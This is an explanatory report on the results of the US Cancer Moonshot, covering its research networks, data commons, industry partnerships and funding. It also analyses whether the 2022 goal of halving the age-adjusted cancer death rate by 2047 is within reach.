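The Drug Resistance and Sensitivity Network looked for new drug targets and other ways to stop tumors from resisting treatment. The approaches Rathmell listed under the drug resistance recommendation include combining drugs, keeping a drug from leaking out of the cell, and changing the tissue around the tumor. The network was probably one of the cheaper programs toward the end. When the National Cancer Institute broke down its leftover Moonshot money by recommendation, drug resistance had received $2.2 million, compared with $8.8 million for the adult immunotherapy network and $14.6 million for patient engagement.

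The best evidence of benefit to patients under this heading came from NCI's own hospital rather than from the network. Doctors there gave ViPOR, a combination of five drugs, to people with lymphoma that no longer responded to standard treatment. Christopher Melani, one of the doctors, said that many of these patients would otherwise have died within a year. A good proportion were alive after two years and some after four. The trial had no comparison group, so his estimate of what would have happened without the drugs rests on experience with similar patients. NCI's list of Moonshot projects includes a follow-up trial, ViPOR-P, but not the original, so the Moonshot may have paid only for the follow-up.

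### Getting people screened for colorectal cancer

Screening for colorectal cancer can find growths before they turn malignant, but many adults skip it. Accelerating Colorectal Cancer Screening and follow-up through Implementation Science (ACCSIS) funds trials of ways to get more people screened, such as mailing them a stool test to use at home. The trials also test ways to make sure that people with an abnormal result go on to have a colonoscopy.

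ACCSIS is the Moonshot program whose success is easiest to measure, because a clinic can count how many of its patients completed a test before and after a change, or compare itself with clinics that changed nothing. Rathmell gave no such figure for the program as a whole. She instead put it on the same slide as an NCI estimate that prevention and screening averted 4.7 million deaths from five cancers between 1975 and 2020. Almost all of those deaths were averted before the Moonshot could have made any difference.

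Besides funding ACCSIS, NCI gave cancer centers extra money to help their patients quit smoking. It also ran trials of electronic questionnaires that alert a care team when a patient's symptoms get worse, and paid for trials of vaccination against human papillomavirus.

### Papers, patents and the missing evaluation

By the end of 2023 the Moonshot had produced more than 3,400 publications, 89 clinical trials and 78 patent filings, according to Rathmell. She counts 235 grants, an average of about $7.7 million of Moonshot money per grant, though not all of the money went to grants. The White House budget office counts differently, and the yearly figures on its page *21st Century Cures Act* add up to 159 awards, nearly half of them in the first two years.

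These numbers don't measure health. A trial is counted whether or not the treatment works, and a laboratory can publish many papers without helping anyone. The Congressional Research Service gave similar counts for the first four years and concluded that the full effect on health "remains unknown". It noted that research takes a long time to reach patients, and cited an analysis linking NCI's spending in the early 1970s to drugs that the FDA approved decades later. The cancer death rate doesn't show the effect either, because it was already falling by about 2 percent a year between 2015 and 2019, mostly before Moonshot research could have affected it.

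In one useful comparison, NCI set 1,150 Moonshot papers against nearly 57,000 others it had supported through the same types of grant (Singer 2021, *Cancer Moonshot 2017-2023*). After adjustment for subject and year, a larger share of the Moonshot papers were among the most cited 1 percent and 10 percent. This suggests that the money did not go to weak laboratories. It doesn't prove that the Moonshot improved their work, because the panel had picked subjects where progress was already fast, and large networks tend to produce highly cited papers.

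In 2021, NCI director Norman Sharpless and deputy director Dinah Singer published a midpoint assessment, *Progress and potential* (Sharpless and Singer, 2021), that called the Moonshot a "visionary effort". Singer had co-chaired the Blue Ribbon Panel and helped to design and run the program she was judging. NCI's staff know the work best and have good reason to report on it, but an outsider would have been more likely to ask which programs had disappointed.

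Singer told NCI's advisers that the institute would collect data and then make a final assessment at a date not yet set. Three years later, the "Assessing Impact" part of Rathmell's presentation still consisted of counts of papers, grants, patents and collaborations, along with figures on new investigators and data sharing. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the seven years, and the Cures Act did not require one. The Act required NIH to report to Congress each year on its spending, the projects, and whether they were advancing NIH's strategic plan, which NIH could do without saying whether any project had worked.

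### After the last installment

The final $216 million came in fiscal 2023. President Biden asked Congress for $716 million for fiscal 2024, enough to replace that sum and add $500 million. He also wanted to renew the program through 2026 with $2.9 billion in mandatory funding. By September 2023, nobody in Congress had introduced a bill to renew it.

The Moonshot had been easy to fund because its Cures Act money did not count toward the federal spending ceilings. Once that money ran out, any replacement would count toward the ceilings, which Congress had just tightened, so it would have to come at the expense of other spending. In March 2024 Congress raised NCI's regular budget by $120 million, a little more than half of what the institute had lost, so its total funding fell by $96 million. ASCO (2024), the main American society of cancer doctors, saw the increase as an effort to keep Moonshot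 work going, but thought it too small.

Scientists with no connection to the Moonshot felt the effects. Rathmell (2024), in *Fiscal Year 2024 Appropriation Brings Clarity and Difficult Choices*, announced that NCI would pay most continuing grants at 95 percent of what it had promised. For most new grants, it would fund only proposals that ranked in the top 10 percent. These limits were due partly to inflation and partly to the cost of continuing research that the Moonshot had started. They fell on other cancer research, whereas critics in the 1970s had accused the cancer program of taking money from other kinds of medical research.

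NCI had saved some of the money, so the Moonshot's own projects did not end suddenly. The institute spent $117 million of the leftover money in fiscal 2024 (National Cancer Institute) and almost $114 million in 2025, together about an eighth of the original $1.8 billion. The 2025 money supported 42 continuing research projects and nine new or renewed ones, and another $41 million went to shared resources such as data centers. The programs that Rathmell presented at the end of 2024 included the tumor atlases, which had released new data that November, and a network that aims to develop drugs against fusion proteins in childhood cancers.

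Congress has not replaced the Moonshot money. It held NCI's budget flat in fiscal 2025 and raised it to $7.35 billion in 2026, which is $32 million more than in the last year of Moonshot funding but less after inflation. The section of the Cures Act that created the Innovation Account expired on September 30, 2026. Programs that are still running depend on the remaining savings or on NCI's regular budget, where they compete with everything else NCI funds.

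### What changed since 1971

The Moonshot did best on the first of the four charges against the 1971 program, that it had promised more than the biology could support. The Cures Act did not promise a cure or set a deadline for one. NCI's own goals were to speed up understanding, share data and encourage cooperation. These goals were achievable, but they were so loose that almost any result would have met them.

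The Moonshot answered critics who thought project selection was closed to outsiders better than it answered those who thought peer review was too cautious. It also did more than its predecessor to carry findings to patients. The screening and symptom trials tested ways to get proven methods into use in ordinary clinics. Someone still has to pay for the methods once a trial ends, however, and NCI cannot make clinics adopt them.

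The Moonshot did least to address the problem of weak projects continuing because nobody has to stop them. NCI issued second rounds of funding calls for the adult and pediatric immunotherapy networks, the fusion protein program and ACCSIS. Those programs may well have deserved renewal, but neither Singer nor Rathmell gave results that would let an outsider tell whether the renewals were earned or automatic. The dedicated money expired on schedule for every program at once, whatever each had achieved. Lowy promised in 2023 that NCI would keep supporting "the most promising" projects if it had the funds, but he didn't say how it would pick them.

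## Shared data systems and research partnerships with drug companies

Two of the Blue Ribbon Panel's recommendations, the national data system and the tumor atlases, were for things that no single laboratory has much reason to build. A laboratory that cleans up its data, labels it fully and posts it where others can find it does all the work, while most of the benefit goes to other people, some of them rivals for the next discovery. Every laboratory has this same incentive, so they share less data than all of them would like. *Ten lessons for data sharing with a data commons* uses the term "data gap" for the resulting shortage of well-curated biomedical data in a common format, despite the abundance of biomedical data overall.

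Every company that sells immunotherapy would like a reliable test of which patients will respond, but a company that paid for one alone would also be helping its competitors. In a precompetitive partnership, rival companies jointly pay for tools or data that all of them need and none of them sells. Public money can also pay for these. These incentives explain why too little shared infrastructure gets built, but whether a particular database is worth its cost depends partly on who uses it.

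### The Genomic Data Commons

NCI began planning the Genomic Data Commons (GDC) in 2014 and built it with the University of Chicago and the Ontario Institute for Cancer Research, according to Staudt's *NCI Genomic Data Commons*. It opened on June 6, 2016, three months before the panel reported, so the Moonshot did not create it. The Cancer Letter described it at the time as a $20 million portal with genomic information from 14,500 patients. Many came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an earlier project that had analyzed more than 11,000 tumors of 33 types.

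The Genomic Data Commons (GDC) stores DNA and RNA sequences from tumors, along with clinical records and details of the tissue samples. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and software matches the fragments to a reference human genome to list the tumor's mutations. Laboratories use different programs and settings, so two of them can get different lists from the same tumor. Merging these lists could make differences in software look like differences between patients.

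The GDC therefore collects the raw sequences and processes them all with the same programs. Louis Staudt, who directed NCI's cancer genomics center, said in The Cancer Letter's *NCI’s Staudt and Kibbe* that other groups were sharing "very derived data that is divorced from the actual data". For clinical records, NCI's *Genomic Data Commons* describes a data dictionary that defines each field and the type of entry it accepts. The dictionary makes records from different hospitals comparable, but it can't fill in information that a hospital didn't record.

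NIH requires many of the scientists it funds to share their genomic data. The GDC processes their submissions at no charge, so a small laboratory without its own data specialists benefits from contributing.

Use of the GDC has grown a great deal. Staudt put the number of users at more than 73,000 in January 2021, and NCI's *The Genomic Data Commons at the Ten-Year Mark* (2026) reports 233,000 unique visitors in March 2026. Staudt's figure counts internet addresses rather than people, and the later one may use a different method, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, the American Association for Cancer Research had only about 50,000 members in 2021, so the GDC clearly reaches far beyond the laboratories that supplied the data. It now holds more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) from 91 projects. The $20 million it had cost by its opening looks well spent, although that sum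 leaves out ten years of storage, staff and computing.

### One query through the wider system

The GDC became the first part of a larger system, the Cancer Research Data Commons (CRDC). *A Comprehensive Infrastructure for Big Data in Cancer Research* presented the plan for the CRDC as a response to the panel's call for linked databases. The CRDC now has seven data commons, including separate ones for genomes, proteins and medical images. NCI's *Connecting Data to Accelerate Cancer Research* reports that it holds more than 17 petabytes of data from 533 studies and over 200,000 people. The same page reports more than 100,000 users a year, while NCI's *CRDC Insights* reports more than 100,000 a month, so the total number of users is unclear.

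A researcher can use the GDC's website to check whether breast cancer patients whose tumors have a mutation in a certain gene die sooner than others. She selects the breast cancer cases and divides them by whether the gene is mutated. A recently added tool then compares the survival of the two groups and draws a graph, which used to take several separate analyses. Since April 2026 she can also open tissue slides and scans from many of the same patients, held in the imaging commons, where anyone may view them.

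If patients with a mutation do worse, a researcher may want to search the raw sequences for changes that the standard programs missed. NIH controls access to these files because a person's DNA can identify them. She requests access through dbGaP, NIH's database of genetic studies. Once NIH approves the request, she uses her NIH credentials to sign in to the Seven Bridges Cancer Genomics Cloud, a commercial platform. It can list the restricted datasets open to her, a feature NCI added to save researchers time. She can then run her analysis where the data is stored instead of downloading enormous files.

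Researchers often have trouble combining DNA sequences with protein measurements and scans from other projects. A search tool called the Cancer Data Aggregator can look for matching records in several commons at once, but *Building Flexible, Scalable, and Machine Learning-Ready Multimodal Oncology Datasets* reports that formats, standards and quality checks differ so much between collections that researchers must put significant effort into making the data uniform. NCI specialists Brady, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *NCI Cancer Research Data Commons*, name the variety of ways to describe data and the scattered storage as the two biggest hurdles to using it. The panel had asked for linked databases eight years earlier, and linking them was still the hard part. Running the same software on all the data works for DNA sequences, but it can't reconcile projects that recorded different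 things about their patients.

NCI has also reduced the number of cloud platforms it offers researchers. It once promoted three, recommending them for different kinds of user. One, FireCloud, later became Terra, which stopped hosting Cancer Genome Atlas data in August 2025 and now retrieves it from the GDC (Terra, 2025). Another, ISB-CGC, announced in *Cancer Gateway in the Cloud* that the copy of the CRDC's files on Google's cloud would close on February 16, 2026, leaving the one on Amazon's. By June, NCI's *CRDC Components* (2026) had a heading for a single "Cloud Resource". ISB-CGC gave no reason for the closure, but cost probably played a part, since a second copy of many petabytes is expensive to keep.

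### The tumor atlases

Most of the GDC's sequences come from whole pieces of tumor, which blend thousands of cells. The Human Tumor Atlas Network (HTAN), which NCI launched with Moonshot money in September 2018, instead maps individual cells, as the panel had proposed. Sage Bionetworks, a nonprofit that helps run the network's data center, counts 14 atlases covering 2,372 cases and 20 organs, with 334 terabytes of data.

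The network's research centers may use any laboratory method that suits their work, so no single set of programs could process all their data. The centers instead agreed on how to describe it. Working groups drafted 18 standards, and 136 people from the centers sent 871 comments on them. Software now checks each submission against the resulting standards. Some problems, such as labeling cancer cells, have no fully satisfactory solution. The usual catalog of cell types mostly describes healthy cells, so curators label a cancer cell as the healthy type it probably came from.

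Anyone can download the processed data after a free registration, while raw sequences require NIH's approval, as in the GDC. By September 2024 NIH had approved 113 plans to use the restricted files. The collection's volume and variety had made it hard to use. *Analysis of clinical, single cell, and spatial data* (Gibbs, Pozhidayeva and colleagues, 2025) describes tables in Google's cloud that make it easier to search.

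One of the network's main findings concerns rare tumor cells in a transitional state, which have lost some features of their original type. In a conference presentation, NCI (2026) reported that these cells often recur across tumor subtypes and tend to go with a poor outcome. A single team could have found them in one cancer, but seeing how widespread they are required comparable data from several. The finding fits the panel's idea that many forms of drug resistance lead to the same few cell states. It doesn't yet show that the cells cause the poor outcomes.

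Clinical information has been harder to collect than cells. At the end of the first phase, records lacked a primary diagnosis for 16 percent of participants and an ethnicity for 17 percent. Some of the missing diagnoses may belong to people who had only a precancerous growth, but the gaps limit what researchers can learn by comparing patients. The network aims to release data as soon as a center generates it, but most centers wait until they are about to submit a paper, when journals require it. Waiting lets a laboratory keep its head start over rivals, and journals, which can refuse a paper, seem to influence the timing more than the agency that paid for the research.

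NCI began a second phase of the network in the fall of 2024. By 2026 the network had produced about 200 papers and preprints. It has also held two workshops at which about 90 people worked on 12 projects using its data, partly to identify the data's shortcomings.

### Eleven companies and a common test

The panel wanted immunotherapy to work for more patients, which requires doctors to know in advance who will respond. They look for biomarkers, measurable signs in blood or tissue that predict how a patient will do. Thousands of immunotherapy trials had taken place, but their results were hard to compare because hospitals preserved tissue, tested it and reported results in many different ways, according to Dana-Farber's *Papers recount how research labs learned to work in four part harmony*.

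On October 12, 2017, NIH (2017) announced the Partnership for Accelerating Cancer Therapies (PACT) with 11 drug companies, including Pfizer, Novartis, Genentech and Bristol-Myers Squibb. Each company would pay up to $1 million a year for five years, for a combined $55 million. NIH would add $160 million if it had the funds, bringing the total to $215 million. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity that Congress established to build such alliances, managed the partnership, and the FDA advised it. A twelfth company joined later, and FNIH's *Our mission is to maximize the benefits of immune therapies* gives the total as $220 million.

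PACT built on a network of laboratories run by cancer centers and universities rather than by the companies. NCI had just awarded $53.6 million for four of these laboratories, at Dana-Farber, Stanford, Mount Sinai and MD Anderson, and for a data center at Dana-Farber.

The laboratories first had to make sure that their results agreed. To standardize the imaging of immune cells in tumors, three of them compared their staining methods, scanners and image software. They began with each laboratory's own procedures, then combined them and tested the combined method on a separate set of tissues. The network published its comparisons in 2021 and put its procedures online. This part of the partnership was fully precompetitive, since anyone could use the methods, including companies that had paid nothing.

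The data are less open. NCI's *Cancer Immune Monitoring and Analysis Centers and Cancer Immunologic Data Center* describes a "closed network" whose PACT members can use the data to develop their own drugs. The companies kept ownership of their drugs and, presumably, of whatever they learned by applying the data to them. Outside researchers can request data through dbGaP, but each trial's contracts determine how much they get and when. NCI concedes that this makes sharing "complicated".

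Early access was probably one of the companies' main reasons to pay. If everyone received the data at the same time, a company could save its $1 million a year and wait. But the members' head start also delays access for everyone else, including academic scientists whose taxes helped pay for the work. The partnership gave its members this advantage in order to benefit the public, which is defensible as long as the data are eventually released.

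Results have come out slowly. After four and a half years, Thurin, Patton and colleagues (2022) counted 35 trials with more than 2,000 patients in *Concept for Renewal of Cancer Immune Monitoring and Analysis Centers (CIMACs)*. The network had published its analyses of four trials, and papers on five more were in preparation. Some delay is expected because trials take years to enroll and follow patients. Since then, according to *Modular and cloud-based bioinformatics pipelines for high-confidence biomarker detection*, the network has found biomarkers in trials for acute myeloid leukemia, a type of lung cancer and Hodgkin lymphoma. In the lung cancer trial, certain patterns of immune activity predicted survival. Such patterns often fail to predict outcomes in new patients, so doctors would need confirmation before relying on them.

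The network's budget was also much smaller than the announced $215 million. By 2022, PACT had added $23 million to NCI's awards and NCI another $1 million, bringing the total for the laboratories and data center to $77.6 million, a little more than a third of the announced amount. Trials and management presumably account for some of the rest, so the difference does not show how much pledged money went unpaid.

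In March 2022 NCI's staff asked for $61.75 million to run the network for five more years. Their plan included no company money and proposed a limited competition instead of opening the awards to everyone. NCI's scientific advisers asked why the competition should be limited and how NCI would remove a laboratory that performed badly. Norton Zinder's committee had pressed NCI on the same points in 1974. The advisers found the written answers satisfactory, and NIH went ahead with a limited call.

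The government's side of the partnership has continued, but it is much less clear whether the companies have kept paying. MD Anderson's laboratory received $1.83 million in fiscal 2024, according to AI Analytics' *MD Anderson Cancer Immune Monitoring and Analysis Center MDA-CIMAC*, and the five-year plan covers 2025 and 2026. NCI opened a new commons for clinical data in September 2024 and planned to put the network's data there, which should make the data easier for outsiders to find.

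### The NCI Formulary

The NCI Formulary, which opened in January 2017, spares scientists from having to negotiate with each company whose experimental drugs they want to test. NCI said a negotiation could take up to 18 months, and combining drugs from two companies required two negotiations. Under the Formulary, NCI agrees on terms with each company in advance, and researchers can then request any drug on the list.

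RAPS's *NCI launches formulary to speed availability* reports that six companies joined the formulary at the start and that each had to review a proposal within 60 days. For laboratory studies, NCI allows the company 30 days and gives the scientist a transfer agreement with fixed terms. NCI officials told Outsourcing-Pharma's *Drug formulary looks to accelerate clinical trial start up* (2017) that they hoped to cut the time needed to start a study from more than a year to about six months. They thought the formulary's real strength was making it easier to combine drugs from different companies.

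The companies give up little under the terms in NCI's *About the Formulary*. They supply the drug, and in return they decide which proposals to accept, see all the data, review papers before publication and get an option on inventions. Eli Lilly said in The Cancer Letter's *NCI develops a “formulary” to make it easier for cancer centers* (2017) that the studies would answer questions it might not be able to afford to investigate itself. These terms explain why companies join, but they also let a company turn down a trial that might make its drug look bad.

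Neither NCI nor the company has to pay for the trial. The hospital must show that it has the money before NCI approves the study, so the Formulary speeds up only trials with other funding. An undated NCI summary lists 27 drugs from nine companies, available at more than 300 sites. In 2026 the program was still open to researchers at the main institutions in two of NCI's trial networks. The drug list is useful only if trials follow, so the number of trials started and the time each took would measure success better than the number of drugs.

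### Who pays for maintenance

Ordinary NIH grants suit new projects that end after a few years, not established databases that are meant to keep running. Users want a database to stay the same from year to year, and much of the work is fixing errors, answering questions and paying storage bills. Peer reviewers looking for discoveries will tend to rank that work below a promising experiment, and a database can lose the staff who understand it if there is a gap of even a few months between grants.

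NCI seems to have reached a similar conclusion. UChicago Medicine's *Genomic Data Commons provides unprecedented cancer data resource* describes how NCI pays for the GDC through a subcontract with the Frederick National Laboratory, a privately run federal research center. The PACT network had the same problem on a smaller scale. PACT paid to build the system that tracks tissue samples, but by 2022 the system needed security, upgrades and a help desk, so NCI's staff requested a $4.65 million contract for it. They requested another $3.5 million for a coordinating office after learning that the network needed one. The laboratories stayed on cooperative agreements because their work still included research.

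A long contract protects a useful database, but it can also protect weak work, as the virus program of the 1970s showed. The GDC is easier to defend than that program was because anyone can see whether scientists use it. A childhood cancer dataset that it released in October 2025 was its second most popular by January. NCI would have more trouble showing that scientists use the CRDC as a whole until it settles on one count of users.

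The government can also remove public data. *The Invisible Infrastructure* (Clinical Research News, 2026) quotes a speaker at a June 2026 panel as saying that about 30 percent of the public health datasets on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's website came down in early 2025, and that some never returned. The cancer collections have fared better. The GDC has kept adding data, and NCI's *News* (2026) was still posting updates on the CRDC in late September. But a collection is safer when several organizations hold copies, and NCI made its own more dependent on a single company and a single agency's budget when it closed the copy on Google's cloud.

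## The 2022 goal of halving the cancer death rate in 25 years

When President Biden relaunched the Moonshot on February 2, 2022, he set a goal of cutting the country's age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least 50 percent over the next 25 years, or by 2047, according to the White House's *President Biden Reignites Cancer Moonshot to End Cancer as We Know It* (2022). Anyone can check progress toward this goal against federal statistics. The Blue Ribbon Panel had hoped to make a decade of progress in five years, but it never said how anyone would recognize that progress.

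Biden's officials avoided the word "cure", which Obama had used in 2016, because there are more than 200 types of cancer and no single cure could end them all. In The Cancer Letter's *Biden reignites Cancer Moonshot, convenes “Cancer Cabinet” to increase screening* (2022), one official said they were choosing their words "so that we can hold ourselves accountable".

### A Cancer Cabinet and no new money

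NCI had spent most of the first Moonshot's money on research. For the second, Biden set up a Cancer Cabinet of 19 departments, agencies and White House offices, which Danielle Carnival coordinated from the White House. Its members included the agency that runs Medicare, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which promotes vaccination. Many of the policy issues that the 2016 panel had set aside are outside NCI's control, so it made sense to bring in agencies that could act on them.

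The most concrete part of the announcement was a call for screening. Americans had missed more than 9.5 million cancer screenings during the pandemic. The administration wanted to make up for them with at-home tests, mobile clinics, and new screening sites through NCI's cancer centers. It also wanted NCI to evaluate blood tests that screen for many cancers at once, and it promised to speed up work on nearly eliminating cervical cancer through screening and vaccination.

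Biden's other goal was to improve the experience of patients and their families, for example by helping them navigate treatment and cope with its cost. NCI director Norman Sharpless told the institute's advisory board that scientists usually describe their opportunities in terms of genes and cells, whereas the new plan started from cancer's effects on people's daily lives (The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden’s Moonshot 2.0 goal*). The White House didn't say how it would measure any improvement, a defect this goal shared with the 2016 target.

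The relaunch came with no specific funding. Medical Xpress' *Biden relaunches cancer 'moonshot' to halve death rate* (2022) reported that $400 million of the original $1.8 billion was left for 2022 and 2023. Biden said he would do his part on funding and urged Congress to pay for ARPA-H, but his later request to renew the Moonshot money failed. A cabinet of officials can still persuade agencies to use their existing budgets, but that works better for screening, which most insurers already had to cover for free, than for research. Jed Manocherian, who chairs the advocacy group ACT for NIH, complained at the time that NCI could fund only one in eight worthwhile applications.

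### A lower rate is not the same as fewer deaths

Sharpless said the latest cancer death rate was 146 per 100,000 people a year, so halving it meant reaching 73. He called this "very achievable".

He also defended the choice of measure. Survival after diagnosis, the most familiar statistic, can improve without anyone living longer. If a test finds a tumor three years sooner but the patient dies on the same day she would have anyway, her measured survival is three years longer. Statisticians call this lead-time bias. It does not affect the death rate, which is important for a campaign that relies so heavily on screening. Sharpless warned that the new blood tests might not work, and that screening can lead doctors to treat cancers that would never have done harm. His deputy, Douglas Lowy, had persuaded NCI to stop calling the tests "early detection" tests because nobody had proved that they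 find cancer early.

Age adjustment, however, makes the goal easy to misread. *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented*, an analysis of screening, describes the goal as halving the number of cancer deaths, and The Cancer Letter's headline on the relaunch made the same mistake. The two can come far apart, as this hypothetical country with made-up figures shows:

| Hypothetical country | Start | 25 years later |
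|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Cancer deaths per 100,000 of them | 50 | 25 |
| People 65 and over | 20 million | 40 million |
| Cancer deaths per 100,000 of them | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total cancer deaths a year | 250,000 | 225,000 |

If the risk of dying of cancer halved at every age, the age-adjusted death rate would also halve. But if the older population doubled over the same period, the number of deaths might fall by only 10 percent.

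*The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* estimates that the worldwide age-standardized death rate fell by 24 percent over that period while the number of deaths rose by 74 percent. In the United States, about 600,000 people died of cancer in 2019, and *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) projects 626,140 deaths for 2026, although the rate has fallen since 2019. The rate is the right measure of whether prevention and treatment are improving, but hospitals have to plan for the number of patients, and meeting the goal might not reduce that number much.

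### How fast the rate has to fall

If the death rate falls by a fraction *r* in one year, 1 − *r* of it remains. After two years (1 − *r*)² remains, and after 25 years (1 − *r*)^25. The total fall over 25 years is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)^25.

Setting this equal to one half gives *r* = 0.0273, so the rate has to fall by about 2.7 percent every year. The table applies the formula to the paces the country has actually managed:

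| Annual decline | When the country achieved it | Total fall after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 2000–2015 | 30% |
| 1.5% | 2019–2023 | 31% |
| 2.3% | 2016–2019 | 44% |
| 2.7% | Needed for the goal | 50% |

The figures for 2000 to 2019 come from *Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal of a 50% Reduction* (Shiels, Lipkowitz and colleagues, 2023). Meredith Shiels, an epidemiologist at NCI, led the study to find out whether the country was on course to meet the goal. Her team counted deaths from death certificates and got new cases and survival from cancer registries. They looked at all cancers combined and at the six that together cause 57 percent of cancer deaths.

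Shiels told Jungmeyer, in *Analysis Shows Cancer Death Rates Must Decline Faster to Reach ‘Moonshot’ Goal*, that the researchers assumed the 2.3 percent annual decline of 2016 to 2019 would continue from 2022 to 2047. That gave a fall of 44 percent, which matches the result of compounding the annual decline over 25 years. The method is easy to check, but it relies on a trend only a few years long.

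The Institute of Cancer Research's summary of the study, *New study reveals key priorities to guide US President Biden's Cancer Moonshot* (2023), says that the decline for all cancers between 2016 and 2019 was 1.7 percent a year, and that this would lead to a 44 percent fall. That cannot be right, because 1.7 percent a year for 25 years comes to only 35 percent. The study's abstract gives the annual decline as 2.3 percent. The 1.7 percent figure was the annual decline for all the cancers outside the leading six, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI study outlines opportunities to achieve President Biden's Cancer Moonshot goal*.

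### Uneven progress, and a slowdown since 2019

The trend varies widely between cancers. The next table compares the study's results with the National Cancer Institute's newest figures, which run to 2023.

| Cancer | Annual change found by Shiels and colleagues | Annual change, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | −4.7% (2014–2019) | −3.6% |
| Colorectal | −2.0% (2010–2019) | −0.8% |
| Breast | −1.2% (2013–2019) | −1.5% |
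| Prostate | −0.6% (2013–2019) | −0.6% |
| Liver | −0.5% (2016–2019) | −0.3% |
| Pancreatic | +0.2% (2006–2019) | +0.2% |
| All cancers | −2.3% (2016–2019) | −1.5% |

Falling lung cancer deaths contributed most to the faster decline in the overall cancer death rate before 2019. The death rate from prostate cancer fell by 3.4 percent a year until 2013 and has hardly improved since. The death rate from pancreatic cancer was still rising slightly.

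The overall decline has also slowed, and the slowdown probably began before Biden set the goal. The ASCO Post's *2024 Annual Report to the Nation on the Status of Cancer* puts the decline at 1.5 percent a year from 2018 to 2022, down from 2.1 percent before that. NCI's figure for 2019 to 2023 is also 1.5 percent. Longer-term figures also show a slowdown. The rate fell by 32 percent between 1991 and 2019, about 1.4 percent a year, but the total fall had reached only 34 percent by 2023, according to the American Cancer Society.

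The cancer death rate in 2023 was 141.8. If it keeps falling by 1.5 percent a year, it will be about 99 in 2047, well above the goal of 73. Comparing 141.8 with the 146 that Sharpless quoted, which seems to be the 2019 figure, suggests an even slower decline of less than 1 percent a year. But NCI fits a trend to all the years, not just two, and death rates also depend on the population estimates used, so the two rates of decline need not agree.

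Screenings missed during the pandemic can explain very little of the slowdown. In 2020, modelers working with NCI predicted that delays in finding breast and colorectal cancer would cause about 10,000 extra deaths over a decade, or roughly 1,000 a year, in a country where some 600,000 people die of cancer annually. Delayed treatment may have caused additional deaths.

Part of the explanation may be that 2016 to 2019 was an unusually good period. The decline in colorectal cancer deaths, for example, had begun to slow earlier. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* found that the death rate in men fell by 2.7 percent a year from 1999 to 2011 but only 1.2 percent a year from 2012 to 2024. The incidence of several cancers linked to obesity has also been rising, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Annual Report to the Nation*.

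The Moonshot set no interim targets, so no one has to account for a decade of slow progress until the deadline is close. The White House effort ended with Biden's presidency. The closest thing to an interim target is a separate federal goal of 122.7 deaths per 100,000 by 2030, which would require a decline of about 2 percent a year from the 2023 rate. Falling from 146 in 2022 to 73 in 2047 at a constant annual percentage would bring the rate to about 117 in 2030, so the country could meet the federal target and still be behind the pace needed for the Moonshot goal.

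### Modest in 2022, demanding now

In 2022 the goal appeared to require only a modest acceleration. The cancer death rate had recently been falling by 2.3 percent a year, and halving it in 25 years required a decline of 2.7 percent a year. If the recent trend had continued, the rate would have fallen by 44 percent without any help from the Moonshot. This also makes the goal a flawed measure of the program, because existing trends would have accounted for most of the decline.

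The goal is much harder to reach from the current pace, because the death rate would have to fall almost twice as fast for more than two decades. The main reason for doubt is that smoking cannot fall as much again. Siegel and colleagues report that the share of adults who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1964 to 11 percent in 2023, a drop of 31 percentage points.

Lung cancer causes 21 percent of cancer deaths, but it accounts for about half of the recent fall in the overall rate, according to NCI's latest figures. The combined death rate from other cancers is falling by only about 1 percent a year. Even if nobody died of lung cancer in 2047, that rate would have to fall from 112 to 73 per 100,000 people to meet the goal, a decline of 1.8 percent a year.

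The argument from smoking can be overstated, because some of the benefit from past declines in smoking is still to come. People who turn 70 in 2047 were 45 when Biden announced the goal, and they grew up when smoking was already much less common than it had been for their parents. Further declines could also prevent many more deaths, since smoking will cause an estimated 182,830 cancer deaths in 2026, about 29 percent of the total.

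No racial or ethnic group in NCI's figures has a cancer death rate as low as the target of 73. The lowest is 89.5, among Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, and the highest is 159.3, among black Americans. NCI's next director, Monica Bertagnolli, said that halving the rate would be "impossible without addressing cancer health equity". Bringing the rate for black Americans down to the white rate of 148.6 would save many lives, but it would lower the national rate by only one or two points, so reaching 73 requires a steep fall for everyone.

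Treatment gives more reason for hope. Of the 23 types of cancer for which NCI lists recent trends, only lung cancer, ovarian cancer and myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, have death rates falling by 2.7 percent a year or more. Myeloma is the most encouraging because its death rate is falling by 3.7 percent a year even though it has no routine screening test and smoking is not a major cause. Five-year survival rose from 32 percent in the mid-1990s to 62 percent for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. Better drugs are probably the main reason. To meet the goal, researchers would have to make comparable progress against several common cancers, and they have barely started to do so against pancreatic cancer.

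### What work begun in 2022 could achieve by 2047

Many measures against cancer take decades to save lives, but only those that prevent deaths by 2047 count toward the goal.

Helping people quit smoking is among the faster ways to lower the cancer death rate. A smoker who quits at 50 in 2022 will reach 2047 at 75, an age at which lung cancer kills many people, after 25 years of falling risk. Healio's *Cancer death rates ‘must decline faster’ to achieve Moonshot goal* (2023) reports that Bertagnolli wanted to offer proven help with quitting to every American who wants it.

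Vaccination against human papillomavirus takes longer to reduce deaths. A girl vaccinated at 12 in 2022 will be 37 at the 2047 deadline, and more than half of cervical cancers occur in women aged 50 or over. The vaccine could eventually come close to eliminating cervical cancer, but most of the deaths it prevents in her generation would otherwise occur after the deadline.

Shiels and colleagues also recommend wider use of colonoscopy, of hormone therapy to prevent and treat breast cancer, and of tests and treatment for hepatitis B and C, which cause liver cancer. These methods already exist, so they can start saving lives without a new discovery. Colonoscopy still takes time to reduce deaths, because removing a growth prevents a cancer that might have killed the patient many years later. New blood tests for many cancers would take longer, since researchers first have to show in large trials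 that the tests reduce deaths.

More screening would help less than the relaunch's emphasis on it might suggest. *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented* projects that raising the share of people who get the recommended screening for lung, colorectal, breast and cervical cancer by ten percentage points would prevent thousands of deaths. That total covers people's whole lifetimes, so some of the benefit would come too late for the goal.

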